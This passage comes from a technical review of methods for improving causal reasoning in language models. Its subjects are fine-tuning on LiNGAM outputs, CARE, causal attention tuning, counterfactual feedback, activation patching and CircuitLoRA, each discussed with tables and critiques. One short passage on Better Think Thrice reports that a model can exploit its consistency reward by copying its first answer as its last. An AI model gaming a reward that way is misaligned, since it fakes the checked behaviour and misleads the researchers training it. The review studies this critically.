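But Mistral-7B had much less of this problem to begin with. A model that ignored the results and always named the accepted cause would score 1 in scenario 3 and 0 in scenario 4. The original Mistral-7B scored 0.92 and 0.77, so its answers usually followed the result even when it contradicted the names. LLaMa2-13B scored 0.86 in scenario 4, although adding a table of numbers to its prompts had lowered its accuracy by an average of 0.06 in the attribution experiments. It probably had trouble analysing the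 tables, since its answers usually followed the results when the analysis had already been done.

Scenario 1 is the only one that requires knowledge about the world. Fine-tuning raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on it from 0.38 to 0.58. Cai and colleagues attribute this mainly to the model learning the output format, so it may not have become any better at choosing a direction. There are only two directions, so a model that always guessed one would score about 0.50, and with 106 examples it would do as well as the fine-tuned model about 6% of the time. Scores far below 0.50 probably mean that a model often named no direction. For instance, GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2-13B often replied that there was no causal relation, which is the answer to scenario 2.

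All the baselines were language models, but a simple program would have been a more informative baseline. A program that looked up the answers to scenarios 2 to 4 and tossed a coin in scenario 1 would score 0.875 on average. The fine-tuned model got only eight or nine more of the 424 examples right than this program would.

### Following a rule or analysing data

The perfect scores in scenarios 2 to 4 have at least two possible explanations. The model may have learned to follow whatever rule the prompt gives, even when the conclusion seems absurd. Or it may have memorised which answer goes with which pair of results, and no longer needs the rule. To find out, one could swap the rules for scenarios 3 and 4 in the prompt and leave the results alone. If the model then reversed its answers, that would suggest it follows the prompt rather than relying on memorised answers.

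One published description of the method reverses these two rules, with Y as the cause when only the regression of Y on X passes the check. If the same mistake had been in both the training prompts and their labels, the model could have scored 1.00 while giving the opposite of LiNGAM's answer every time.

CORR2CAUSE is a related benchmark that tests whether models can infer causes from descriptions of correlations. *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned on it do well on examples like those in training but fail when the variables have different labels. The 424 test examples use new pairs of variables but the same four scenarios and the same kind of instructions, so they could easily miss a similar failure. A stricter out-of-distribution test could reword the rules, report p-values instead of yes-or-no results, or include a third variable.

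Neither explanation involves analysing numbers. The "data" in the fine-tuning examples is a conclusion that someone has already drawn from a table of measurements, whereas in the attribution experiments it was the table itself, from which the models got little. The model gets no practice at reading columns, fitting regressions or checking residuals, so there is no reason to expect fine-tuning to make it better at using a raw table.

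It might be sensible to have a program run LiNGAM, which it can do exactly and with little compute, and have the language model interpret the output. But in scenarios 2 to 4, a lookup table can also interpret the output. The language model is most useful when the program has no answer or a wrong one. In scenario 1, where the program has no answer, the fine-tuned model did barely better than chance. When the program's answer is wrong, the training discourages the model from using its own knowledge.

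The most direct way to check whether the training corrected the original weakness would be to measure the attribution scores again. If Mistral-7B had learned to use data, its conditional data score (CAD) should rise, and its answers should match the reversed graph more often when the numbers are reversed. Cai and colleagues report no attribution scores for Mistral-7B before or after training. They also had no control model trained on examples chosen without the diagnosis, so their results can't show how much the attribution contributed to the gain.

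### When the numbers deserve less trust

Cai and colleagues acknowledge that their model prioritises numerical results, although its own knowledge may be more reliable when the sample is small or data are missing. They also note that their findings may not generalise because they relied on existing benchmarks.

Their own results suggest that the first problem is serious. On the nine real datasets from the attribution experiments, DirectLiNGAM had an average F1 of 0.30, while GPT-4 Turbo averaged 0.70 from the variable names alone. These scores are for whole graphs, not single pairs, but a model that always adopted DirectLiNGAM's answers would have lost many correct ones.

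To balance the two sources, Cai and colleagues suggest weighting each by how uncertain it is. Bayes' rule shows how this could work. Suppose a model is 90% sure from the names that X causes Y, but LiNGAM's result is that Y causes X. If LiNGAM picks the right direction with probability a, and these are the only two possibilities, the probability that X causes Y is now:

0.9(1 − a) / [0.9(1 − a) + 0.1a]

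If LiNGAM is right 95% of the time on data like these, the probability falls to 32%, and the model should accept the result. If LiNGAM is right only 60% of the time, the probability is still 86%, and the model should keep its original answer. The training examples teach it to accept the result in both cases.

One way to teach a model this balance is to use the true graph as the training label, whatever the algorithm's output. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this in *CARE* with Alibaba's small model Qwen2.5-1.5B. They first repeated a version of the diagnosis on newer models, using Asia, a textbook network of eight variables about lung disease. With the variables' real names, GPT-4.1-mini had an F1 of 0.98, with or without 200 rows of data. With random names, its F1 was 0.21 with the data and zero without it, so its answers still depended mostly on the names.

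They then added the output of several causal discovery algorithms to the prompts that contained 200 rows:

| | Real names, no output | Real names, with output | Random names, no output | Random names, with output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| o4-mini | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.34 |

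The algorithms' output made models worse, as Dong and colleagues emphasise, but mainly GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini when they had the real names. With random names, the output helped all four models. The algorithms scored only about 0.4, so GPT-4.1-mini's mistake was to replace good answers with worse ones. Training a model to follow the algorithm would encourage this mistake, which is the opposite of the one GPT-4 made in scenario 4.

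Their training set, like Cai and colleagues', includes examples designed to counter particular biases. In some, they swapped the variable names without changing the data, to make the names misleading. In others, they removed some of the variables. They changed the column order throughout. After training on thousands of these examples from four networks, the model produced the following F1 scores. All the untrained models also received the algorithms' output.

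| | Asia | Survey | Earthquake | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Real names** | | | | |
| Algorithms | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Best untrained model | 0.99 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.49 |
| CARE | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| **Swapped names** | | | | |
| Algorithms | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Best untrained model | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| CARE | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

The scores with real names are too high for a better balance between knowledge and data to explain. On Survey, neither the algorithms nor any untrained model scored above 0.32, so a model had little to combine, yet CARE scored 0.98. CARE had trained on the same four networks, and only the data samples in the test were new, so it most likely memorized the graphs.

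The scores with swapped names are better evidence, because a memorized list of causes and effects would give wrong answers. CARE still beat the algorithms on all four networks, by between 0.10 and 0.52. But it may have memorized the shape of each graph and used the algorithms' output to work out which name belonged where. Cai and colleagues avoided this problem by testing on new pairs, but their labels did not teach the model to depart from LiNGAM's output. Researchers would need to train a model on true graphs and test it on networks it has never seen to find out whether it has learned when to reject an algorithm's output.

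## Training a model to rely on causes instead of coincidences

Ordinary fine-tuning rewards a model for the right answer, however it got there. If a coincidence predicts the answer as well as the cause does, a model that relies on the coincidence is rewarded as much as one that relies on the cause. Cai and colleagues dealt with this by choosing examples in which relying on the variable names alone would give the wrong answer.

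Researchers can also design the training objective to make a model rely on causes. In *CAT* (Causal Attention Tuning), Han, Zhao and colleagues (2025) penalise a model for paying too little attention to words marked as causes. In *Reasoning Elicitation in Language Models via Counterfactual Feedback*, Hüyük, Xu and colleagues (2024) ask about each case twice, once as it happened and once with the cause changed, and train the model on both answers.

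### The Spurious Token Game

Han and colleagues test their method on an invented task called the Spurious Token Game. Each question lists eight facts about a person, with a number for each, and asks whether the person's cancer risk is high or low. The risk is high if

1.2 × smoking + 0.7 × weight − exercise ≥ 7.2

In the training data, three other numbers depend on these. Yellow fingers is 1.5 times smoking, clothing size equals weight, and hormones is half of exercise, all rounded down. The last two facts, room size and "certain gene", are random. In the out-of-distribution test, all eight numbers are independent. For example:

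| | Smoking | Weight | Exercise | Yellow fingers | Clothing size | Hormones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person in training | 9 | 8 | 2 | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| Person in the test | 9 | 8 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 9 |

Both people score 14.4, so both are at high risk. A model could classify the first person correctly by working backwards from yellow fingers, clothing size and hormones. For the second, the same method would imply a smoking value of 2, a weight of 2 and an exercise value of 18, giving a score of −14.2 and the wrong answer. A harder version of the game has 14 variables and asks for a number from 0 to 100.

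### Penalising too little attention

To mark the causes, Han and colleagues write a few examples by hand and give them to an assistant model, ChatGLM-4-air. The model then lists, for each important word in a training question and its answer, the earlier words that the word depends on. For instance, if William has 2 bottle caps and buys 41 more, the answer 43 depends on "2 bottle caps" and "41 more". The marks become a matrix with a 1 wherever one token is a marked cause of another.

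During training, they average the model's attention over all heads and layers. Each row of the result shows how much attention goes to each earlier token when the model predicts the next one. For each row with marked causes, C is the average attention to the causal tokens and N is the average attention to the others. The added loss is

L = Σ max(0, α − C/N)

A row adds nothing to the loss if C is at least α times N. Suppose a row has ten tokens, three of them causal, and α is 0.3:

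| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.70 | 0.646 |
| Each of the 3 causal tokens | 0.02 | 0.038 |
| Each of the 6 other tokens | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.038 |
| N | 0.134 | 0.127 |
| C/N | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Penalty | 0.15 | 0 |

The penalty disappears even though each causal token still gets slightly less attention than each ordinary one. This can happen because the first token, which often attracts most of the attention regardless of the text, makes N much larger. Han and colleagues found that values of α from 0.05 to 0.35 usually worked best. When the first token attracts this much attention, the penalty mostly keeps the model from giving the causes too little attention, and doesn't require it to give them more than the misleading words.

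They multiply this loss by a weight that shrinks with each pass through the data, then add it to the ordinary next-token prediction loss. Results got worse when α was too high, which they attribute to a conflict with the attention patterns the model learned before fine-tuning.

### How much it helped

This table shows some of the out-of-distribution accuracies, in per cent. The first three columns give the number of training examples in the easier game, where guessing scores 50%.

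| | 400 | 800 | 1,600 | Harder game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA | 86.3 | 64.5 | 88.3 | 49.6 |
| with the attention loss | 89.0 | 90.5 | 89.3 | 58.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, all weights | 53.5 | 79.0 | 79.8 | 25.4 |
| with the attention loss | 62.5 | 79.0 | 83.3 | 55.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, LoRA | 78.5 | 82.0 | 82.0 | 38.7 |
| with the attention loss | 78.5 | 88.0 | 84.3 | 46.1 |

The attention loss raised accuracy in 18 of 20 comparisons and left it unchanged in the other two, with an average gain of 7.6 points. The 20 comparisons include those with TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights.

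Han and colleagues emphasise the two largest gains, Llama's rise from 64.5% to 90.5% and Qwen's from 25.4% to 55.9%. The other gains average 5.3 points. Much of Llama's rise is probably due to one bad run of ordinary training, because ordinary training scored 86% with half as much data and 88% with twice as much. Every experiment used the same random seed, so there are no repeat runs to check this. Qwen would have gained 13 of its 30 points from switching to LoRA without the attention loss.

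They also tried several values of α in the easier game but don't explain how they chose among them. If they used the test scores, the gains are somewhat inflated.

The comparison also gives the model trained with marks more information, because the marks show which facts matter. A model fine-tuned in the ordinary way has to learn this from data in which the causes and the coincidences almost always agree. Anyone who knows the causes could instead shuffle the misleading numbers in the training examples so that they no longer predict the answer. The experiments don't include this simpler remedy.

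On ordinary tests of school maths and science, the average gain was only 1.56 points. Accuracy rose in 32 of 35 comparisons, so the effect is probably real. But the largest rise, from 14% to 21%, was on multiple-choice questions and was still below the 25% or so that guessing would score. A smaller gain makes sense if these tests contain fewer misleading coincidences than a game designed to include them.

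### Attention, reliance and the marks

The method assumes that a model relies on the words it attends to. But average attention is a weak guide to reliance, as the earlier comparisons with measured effects showed, and training could raise attention in heads that hardly affect the answer. The best evidence that the model's reliance changed is its accuracy in the out-of-distribution game, where relying on the misleading numbers leads to mistakes. Han and colleagues' attention maps add little evidence, because the training directly rewarded the pattern they show.

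Causal attribution after training could test the assumption. In the game, an investigator could change only the number for yellow fingers and count how often the answer changes, then do the same for smoking. For word problems, two measures that Cohen-Wang and colleagues use would work:

- **Top-k drop** is the fall in the log-probability of the answer when the investigator removes the k words with the highest scores. Here those would be the marked words.
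- **The linear datamodeling score** is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects of removing random sets of words. Here the prediction would be the number of marked words that remain.

If the training works as intended, both should be higher than after ordinary fine-tuning. Han and colleagues report neither.

The method also assumes that the marks are right. They come from people's ideas about what should matter, which the assistant model extends to new questions, and nobody measured what the trained model used. Even the handwritten examples are questionable. In one, some people are 659 feet into a cave that is 762 feet deep, and the question is how much farther they have to go. The marked causes of the answer, 103, include both distances and the word "and", but not "How much farther", even though asking how deep the cave is instead would change the answer to 762.

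Better marks might not help much. When Han and colleagues had GPT-4o mark the words instead of ChatGLM-4-air, average accuracy on one maths dataset changed by less than two points for every model, although GPT-4o cost over 100 times as much. Either both assistants mark the words well or the exact marks matter little. Training with random marks would help show which. Han and colleagues also warn that someone could use the marks to bias a model, for example by playing down the effects of belonging to a marginalised group.

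Other methods depend less on human judgement. *Learning to Focus* (2025) uses gradients to find tokens that distort a model's reasoning and masks them before training a student model. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a way to find and remove misleading correlations without anyone labelling them.

### Necessary and sufficient causes

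Counterfactual feedback changes the questions and leaves the model's attention alone. It builds on two quantities that Pearl defined and that González and Nori (2024), in *Does Reasoning Emerge?*, used to test language models:

- **The probability of necessity (PN)** concerns cases where the cause and the effect both occurred. It is the share of these in which the effect would not have occurred without the cause.
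- **The probability of sufficiency (PS)** concerns cases where neither occurred. It is the share of these in which the cause would have produced the effect.

If X is the cause, Y is the effect, and 1 means that something occurred:

PN = P(Y would be 0 under do(X = 0) | X = 1, Y = 1)

PS = P(Y would be 1 under do(X = 1) | X = 0, Y = 0)

González and Nori take the whole numbers from 1 to 400, with divisibility by 3 as the cause and divisibility by 6 as the effect. Of these numbers, 66 are divisible by both 3 and 6. None of them would be divisible by 6 if it were not divisible by 3, so PN is 1. Another 267 are divisible by neither. The 134 even numbers among them would be divisible by 6 if they were also divisible by 3, so PS is 134/267, or about 0.50.

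GPT-3.5 Turbo was almost always right about whether a number up to 50 was divisible by 6, but it got more than 25% of the counterfactual versions wrong. GPT-4's answers implied a probability of necessity (PN) of 0.98 and a probability of sufficiency (PS) of 0.51, both very close to the true values, though it did worse on other problems. Both models are old. *RE-IMAGINE* (2025) reports that OpenAI's later o1 did best on a similar test with 50 maths questions. *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) applies necessity and sufficiency to the steps of a chain of thought.

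Counterfactuals about divisibility are strange, because 10 could not have been divisible by 3. Hüyük and colleagues use a more natural puzzle about sweets at a party. Anna is happy if she gets at least 4 and Bill if he gets at least 6. Dave is happy if both of them are, or if he has 10 or more sweets of his own. Suppose Anna gets 2, Bill gets 7 and Dave gets 5:

| Question | Correct answer | Model's answer |
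|---|---|---|
| Is Dave happy? | No | No |
| Suppose Anna is happy regardless of the sweets. Is Dave happy? | Yes | No |

This model gets the fact right but the counterfactual wrong. Its answers imply that Anna's happiness would not have been enough to make Dave happy, when in this case it would have been.

### Scoring two answers together

PN and PS are averages, so a model can get both right while misjudging many individual cases, if its mistakes cancel out. Hüyük and colleagues therefore check each case separately. They sort cases into three classes: the cause was necessary, the cause was unnecessary, or the question doesn't apply because the cause and the effect didn't both occur. The necessity inconsistency rate is how often the model's two answers put a case in the wrong class. Similar rates cover the other three combinations of cause and effect, and the overall inconsistency rate is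 the average of the four.

These definitions have an odd consequence. If only the counterfactual answer is wrong, one of the four classifications is wrong. If the factual answer is wrong, the model assigns the case to the wrong combination of cause and effect, which makes two classifications wrong whether or not the counterfactual answer is right. The overall rate is therefore

[2 × P(factual answer wrong) + P(only counterfactual answer wrong)] / 4

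Suppose two models each give 20 wrong answers to 100 pairs of questions. The inconsistency rate is 5% for the model whose mistakes are all counterfactual and 10% for the one whose mistakes are all factual. So a measure intended to expose weak counterfactual reasoning gives factual mistakes twice as much weight as counterfactual ones.

### Three ways to train on the pairs

Hüyük and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-3 mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion weights, in three ways:

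- **Supervised fine-tuning** trains the model on correct answers to both kinds of question.
- **Direct preference optimisation (DPO)** starts from several answers that the model itself generated for each question. It makes the correct ones more probable relative to the wrong ones.
- **Causal consistency feedback** also uses DPO, but the model answers both questions in one dialogue, and the preference is between pairs of answers. A pair scores 4 if both answers are right, 3 if only the counterfactual one is wrong, and 2 if the factual one is wrong.

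For comparison, they also trained models on only one kind of question. On the party puzzle, this reduced mistakes on that kind of question but did not lower the sufficiency inconsistency rate. Supervised training on both kinds lowered the sufficiency inconsistency rate and the factual error rate, but not the counterfactual error rate. Causal consistency feedback substantially lowered all three rates.

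### What carried over to new questions

The training and test questions in that experiment were about the same cause and effect and differed only in the numbers of sweets, so a model could do well by learning the pattern of answers. Hüyük and colleagues therefore also tested relations the model had not trained on, using the party puzzle and three more realistic problems: choosing a treatment for breast cancer, identifying faults on power lines, and working out how long a download will take.

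The next table gives error rates in per cent for the realistic problems, before and after supervised training on both kinds of question. In the last three kinds of test, A affects B and B affects C.

| Relation tested | Problem | Factual, before | Factual, after | Counterfactual, before | Counterfactual, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | Cancer | 24 | 2 | 29 | 0 |
| | Power lines | 16 | 1 | 27 | 6 |
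| New cause, same effect | Cancer | 24 | 1 | 29 | 20 |
| | Power lines | 16 | 1 | 27 | 26 |
| Same cause, new effect | Cancer | 24 | 26 | 29 | 38 |
| | Power lines | 16 | 14 | 27 | 34 |
| A to C, after training on A to B and B to C | Power lines | 16 | 1 | 27 | 20 |
| | Download | 47 | 24 | 26 | 27 |
| B to C, after training on A to B and A to C | Cancer | 24 | 1 | 29 | 22 |
| | Download | 47 | 25 | 59 | 54 |
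| A to B, after training on A to C and B to C | Download | 50 | 47 | 51 | 49 |

The training worked very well on the relations it covered. On new relations, most of the improvement was in factual answers. With a new cause in the power-line problem, for instance, the overall inconsistency rate fell from 14.5% to 7.0%, while counterfactual errors hardly changed. Because the inconsistency rate gives extra weight to factual mistakes, this drop overstates the improvement in causal reasoning. With a new cause in the cancer problem, training on facts alone reduced counterfactual errors to 21%, and adding counterfactual examples helped almost no further.

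Hüyük and colleagues conclude that the training generalises best when the model learns two links of a chain and is tested on the whole chain. The power-line results support this, since counterfactual errors fell from 27% to 20%, whereas training on facts alone raised them to 31%. In the download problem, however, counterfactual errors did not fall.

The worst failures came from changing the effect. After causal consistency feedback, the model got 80% of the factual questions and 73% of the counterfactual ones wrong in the cancer problem, far worse than guessing. This is probably because the two effects were surgery and therapy, and the guideline in the prompt usually recommends only one of them. A model that had learned when to answer "yes" for one treatment would usually be wrong about the other. Learning to apply the rules would have avoided this problem, because the prompt stated them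 for both treatments.

Results from a version of the party puzzle suggest the same conclusion. In this version, Anna's happiness affects Cory's both directly and through Bill's. After training on Anna's effects on Bill and Cory, no method clearly improved the answers about Bill's effect on Cory. Hüyük and colleagues attribute this to the training examples, which cannot separate Anna's direct effect from the one that goes through Bill. But the prompt also states exactly when Cory is happy, so this explanation works only if the model was learning from the pattern of answers and not from the stated rules. Training on many puzzles with different rules might teach the more general skill, which could then be tested on new puzzles.

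Targeting inconsistency directly did not reliably help either. On the realistic problems, causal consistency feedback led to the lowest inconsistency of the three methods in only two of the six kinds of test (the last two in the table). Supervised training was best in three and ordinary DPO in one.

### Feedback without known answers

All these methods need the correct counterfactual answers, which are easy to calculate for a puzzle but often unavailable elsewhere. *Better Think Thrice* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need for them by having the model answer three times. The model answers a question, changes something in it and answers again, then undoes the change and answers once more. The training rewards the model when the first and last answers match.

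On school maths problems with an added condition, models trained with this reward were more accurate than both the original models and models prompted with worked examples. On questions about altered computer programs, the reward helped Llama models but made some others worse.

A model can easily exploit the reward by copying its first answer as its last, and nothing checks the middle answer. Lin and colleagues had to stop training early to prevent this kind of shortcut. In one response after training, Llama 3.2 3B repeated the change instead of undoing it. Generating the three answers separately would hide the first answer from the model when it writes the last, but it would take more computation and complicate training.

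## Locating the components behind an ability and training only those

Besides the examples and the objective, an investigator can choose which of a model's weights to train. If a few components produce an ability, it seems sensible to train only those. This requires a method for finding the components and evidence that the ones it finds are good ones to train.

### Activation patching

Activation patching combines two runs of a model. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, describe a version called causal tracing, which works like this:

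1. Run the model on a prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", and save the activations. In their example, the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
2. Add random noise to the vectors that represent "The Space Needle" and run the model again. The probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but replace the activation at one layer and one token with the activation saved in step 1. Let the model compute the remaining layers as usual.
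4. Measure how much of the lost probability comes back:

(p(patched) − p(noisy)) / (p(clean) − p(noisy))

If the patch raised the probability of "Seattle" to 0.47, the score would be about 0.5. In practice, Hase and colleagues restored the activations of five neighbouring layers at a time.

The difference between the two runs determines what the patch explains. Adding noise to a subject helps locate where the model carries information about it. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (Dura, Öztürk and Tekir, 2026) compared a prompt that led a small model to reason through a maths problem step by step with one that led it to answer immediately. Patching one attention head at a time hardly changed the immediate answers. Only patching many heads together made the output resemble the one produced after reasoning.

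### Estimating the effect of every connection

Patching requires a new run for each test, so testing the connections between components as well as the components themselves takes a lot of compute. Each connection, or edge, carries the output of one component to the input of a later one. A circuit is a set of components and edges that reproduces the model's behaviour on a task.

Edge attribution patching estimates the effects from gradients. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, use a version with integrated gradients, which Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov developed. The score of an edge is

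|(e_corrupted − e_clean) · (1/m) Σₖ ∇L(eₖ)|

Here e is the activation that the edge carries, L is the loss, and the eₖ are m points on the path between the clean and corrupted activations. The formula multiplies the change in the activation by the average gradient along the path. Wang, Hu and colleagues use five points.

Averaging gradients helps when an effect has a ceiling. Suppose L rises by 1 for each unit of e until e reaches 1, then stays flat. The clean activation is 2 and the corrupted one is 0, so the true change in L has size 1. When e is 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2, the gradients are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.4, and multiplying it by the difference of 2 between the activations gives an estimate of 0.8. Using only the gradient at the clean activation would give an estimate of zero.

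Because the formula takes an absolute value, an edge that helps with the task can get the same score as one that hurts. A circuit can also be faithful to a model that performs badly. Wang, Hu and colleagues studied Pythia-1.4B, a small open model that got only 18% of addition and subtraction problems right. A circuit with 5% of the model's edges reproduced 78% of its measured behaviour on those problems.

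### Causal head gating

Another method, *Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025), separates the attention heads that help a model produce the correct text from those that hinder it. It multiplies each head's output by a gate, a number between 0 and 1. An optimiser adjusts the gates to make the correct text more probable, while the model's weights stay frozen.

This alone would leave a gate's value hard to interpret, because a gate might stay near 1 simply because closing it makes no difference. Nam and colleagues therefore fit the gates twice from the same starting point, once with a small pressure to open them and once with a small pressure to close them:

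| Role of the head | Gate under pressure to open | Gate under pressure to close |
|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | High | High |
| Interfering | Low | Low |
| Irrelevant | High | Low |

A head with gate values G⁺ and G⁻ has a facilitation score of G⁻, an interference score of 1 − G⁺ and an irrelevance score of G⁺(1 − G⁻). If G⁺ is 0.98 and G⁻ is 0.03, the scores are 0.03, 0.02 and 0.95, so the head is almost certainly irrelevant in that fit.

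In another fit it may not be. Nam and colleagues repeated the procedure ten times for each of four Llama 3 models and three kinds of task. These are the percentages of heads in Llama-3.2-3B with a facilitation score of at least 0.5:

| | In all ten fits | In at least one fit |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 1.5 | 67.9 |
| Commonsense | 4.5 | 75.4 |
| Maths | 24.6 | 75.1 |

Redundancy would explain much of this. If either of two heads can do a job, one fit may keep the first and close the second, while another does the opposite. An "irrelevant" head is therefore one the model can do without as long as certain others remain. An investigator who trains only the facilitating heads could train quite a different set depending on which fit they use.

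Nam and colleagues also fitted gates that preserve one skill while suppressing another. Using five simple word tasks, they tried to suppress the model's ability to follow a written instruction but keep its ability to infer a task from examples. On a sixth task, making nouns plural, accuracy with an instruction fell from 98% to zero, while accuracy with examples fell only to 92%. When they instead tried to suppress the ability to infer a task from examples and keep the ability to follow an instruction, accuracy with examples fell to zero, but accuracy with an instruction also dropped to 21%.

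### What the results establish

The position paper *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses Pearl's three levels to sort claims about a model's internals. If some activations predict whether a model will refuse a request, that is an association. Activation patching is an intervention, and it identifies how much setting a component to a new value changes the output, on average over the prompts tested.

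Researchers often describe such a result as finding "the mechanism" for a behaviour, which implies three further claims:

- **The component is necessary.** Restoring one layer may bring back "Seattle", but the model might also have answered correctly without that layer.
- **The component is unique.** Restoring a different layer might work equally well.
- **The result generalises.** The component may matter less for prompts with different wording or a different subject.

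An investigator can test whether a component is necessary by rerunning the same prompt with the component's output set to zero, as Dura and colleagues did with their heads. Joshi and colleagues class necessity as a counterfactual claim, because it concerns what the model would have done on a particular prompt without the component, and they say such claims remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too pessimistic for a single component in a known network. The harder problems are choosing a baseline and allowing for redundancy, as they are when removing parts of a prompt.

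In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. That figure depends on how they interpret common verbs such as "encodes", which they count as a possible counterfactual claim, though many researchers may use it more loosely. Joshi and colleagues attribute the mismatch to unsettled terminology and don't conclude that the findings are unreliable.

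### From causing a behaviour to being worth training

The argument for training the components that attribution identifies goes roughly as follows:

1. A small set of components produces the ability.
2. Interventions can identify that set.
3. Changing the weights of those components is the most efficient way to change the ability, and disturbs the rest of the model least.
4. So if we can train only a limited number of weights, we should train those.

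The third premise is the most doubtful. Patching replaces a component's output with a precomputed one, but training must find weights that compute a useful output from the input the component receives.

Suppose answering a question takes two facts. An early component passes on only the first, and a later component writes the answer from whatever it receives. Fine-tuning then teaches the early component to pass on both facts. If we copy the later component's output from the fine-tuned model into the original, the original will answer correctly, so the later component appears fully responsible for the improvement. But training only the later component would fail, because the second fact never reaches it.

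### Editing a fact where it seems to be stored

Hase and colleagues tested the third premise on 652 simple facts that GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights, could complete correctly. For each fact, they used causal tracing to measure the effect of restoring the MLPs around each layer. They then used ROME, an editing method that makes a small, targeted change to the weights of one MLP, to make the model give a false answer, such as placing a Spanish university in Sweden. They tried the edit separately at nine of the model's 28 layers.

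They scored each edit by how far it raised the probability p of the false answer, as a fraction of the largest possible rise:

(p(after) − p(before)) / (1 − p(before))

The size of the tracing effect at a layer barely predicted how well edits there worked, although edits should work better at layers with larger effects if it helps to edit a fact where it is stored. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's usual choice for this model, and near zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effects raised this only to 94.8%.

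Those two percentages make tracing look less informative than it is, because ROME left little variation to explain. Its average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so much of the variation probably comes from its failures at that layer. Experiments with more room for improvement give better evidence. Hase and colleagues tried four editing methods, including ordinary fine-tuning of one or five layers, and five goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. On average, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation, and tracing effects never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

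Tracing was most informative when the goal was to make the model give the right answer despite noise in the subject. That goal closely matches the tracing procedure but has little practical use. Even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

Hase and colleagues suggest that information builds up gradually across layers, so an edit at one layer can override what several others contribute. Many layers could store a given fact, but only some do. If so, causal tracing shows where the model carries a fact, but not necessarily where changing the weights would best alter the answer. This explanation fits ROME's success at almost every layer, but they left it for others to test.

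Causal tracing can still be useful for editing despite this result. ROME edits layer 6 partly because of tracing effects averaged over many facts, and that layer works well. Tracing an individual fact failed as a way to choose the layer for editing that fact. Replacing one fact is also a much smaller change than teaching a model a new ability, and the experiments used short prompts and two older models.

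### Giving more capacity to the layers that change

The best evidence in favour of choosing layers this way comes from arithmetic. Wang, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B and compared its circuits before and after. The edges changed two to three times as much as the components did, mostly in the middle layers. They used this to design CircuitLoRA, a variant of LoRA:

1. Find the circuit for the task in the original model.
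2. Fine-tune the model and find the circuit again.
3. Add up the changes in edge scores for each layer, and select the five layers that changed most.
4. Train with a high LoRA rank in those five layers and a lower rank in the other 19.

For comparison, they gave the high rank to five random layers. These are the percentages of correct answers, averaged over five runs:

| | Weights trained | Add or subtract | Multiply or divide | Sequences | Lowest common multiple | Linear functions |
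|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0% | 18.3 | 39.8 | 15.7 | 18.8 | 32.0 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 0.88% | 78.4 | 95.5 | 83.4 | 91.2 | 97.3 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 1.75% | 80.5 | 96.3 | 92.7 | 92.8 | 98.6 |
| Random layers, ranks 8 and 32 | 0.72% | 77.5 | 95.5 | 81.7 | 90.4 | 97.7 |
| CircuitLoRA, ranks 8 and 32 | 0.72% | 82.7 | 96.0 | 92.2 | 92.6 | 99.4 |

CircuitLoRA beat random layers on every task, by an average of 4.0 points. It also did about as well as rank-32 LoRA with less than half as many trained weights. With higher ranks, the average advantage over random layers was about two points. (The paper gives those ranks as 32 and 64, but the reported number of weights fits 16 and 64.)

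The comparison with random layers makes this evidence persuasive because it holds the number of trained weights constant and changes only their location. However, the main results don't include the variation between runs, and the researchers identified circuits using the same 20% of the data on which they measured accuracy. This overlap probably had only a small effect, because choosing five layers can't give the model much information about the answers, but a separate set of examples would have avoided the problem.

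CircuitLoRA also requires an initial round of fine-tuning to find the layers, so an investigator already has a fine-tuned model before the method begins. The extra work makes most sense if the same layers can be reused for other tasks. Wang, Hu and colleagues tested this on two-step problems such as (61 − 45) × 45. Accuracy was 65.5% when they combined the circuits for the two separate operations, 67.2% with the circuit for the whole problem, 62.3% with random layers and 61.1% with rank-16 LoRA.

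CircuitLoRA supports a weaker conclusion than the original argument does, because it trains every layer and gives some of them more capacity. It also chooses which layers get more capacity by how much an earlier round of training changed their edges, rather than by how much they contribute to the model's existing ability.

### Tuning 32 heads and one MLP

*Tracing and Dissecting How LLMs Recall Factual Knowledge for Real World Questions* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2025) is a more literal application. It studied how models answer questions such as "Can Harry Potter book a flight on Asiana Airlines?" Patching and related methods suggested that attention heads retrieve several facts about Harry Potter, for instance that he is a wizard and that he is fictional. A later MLP favours the fact needed to answer the question.

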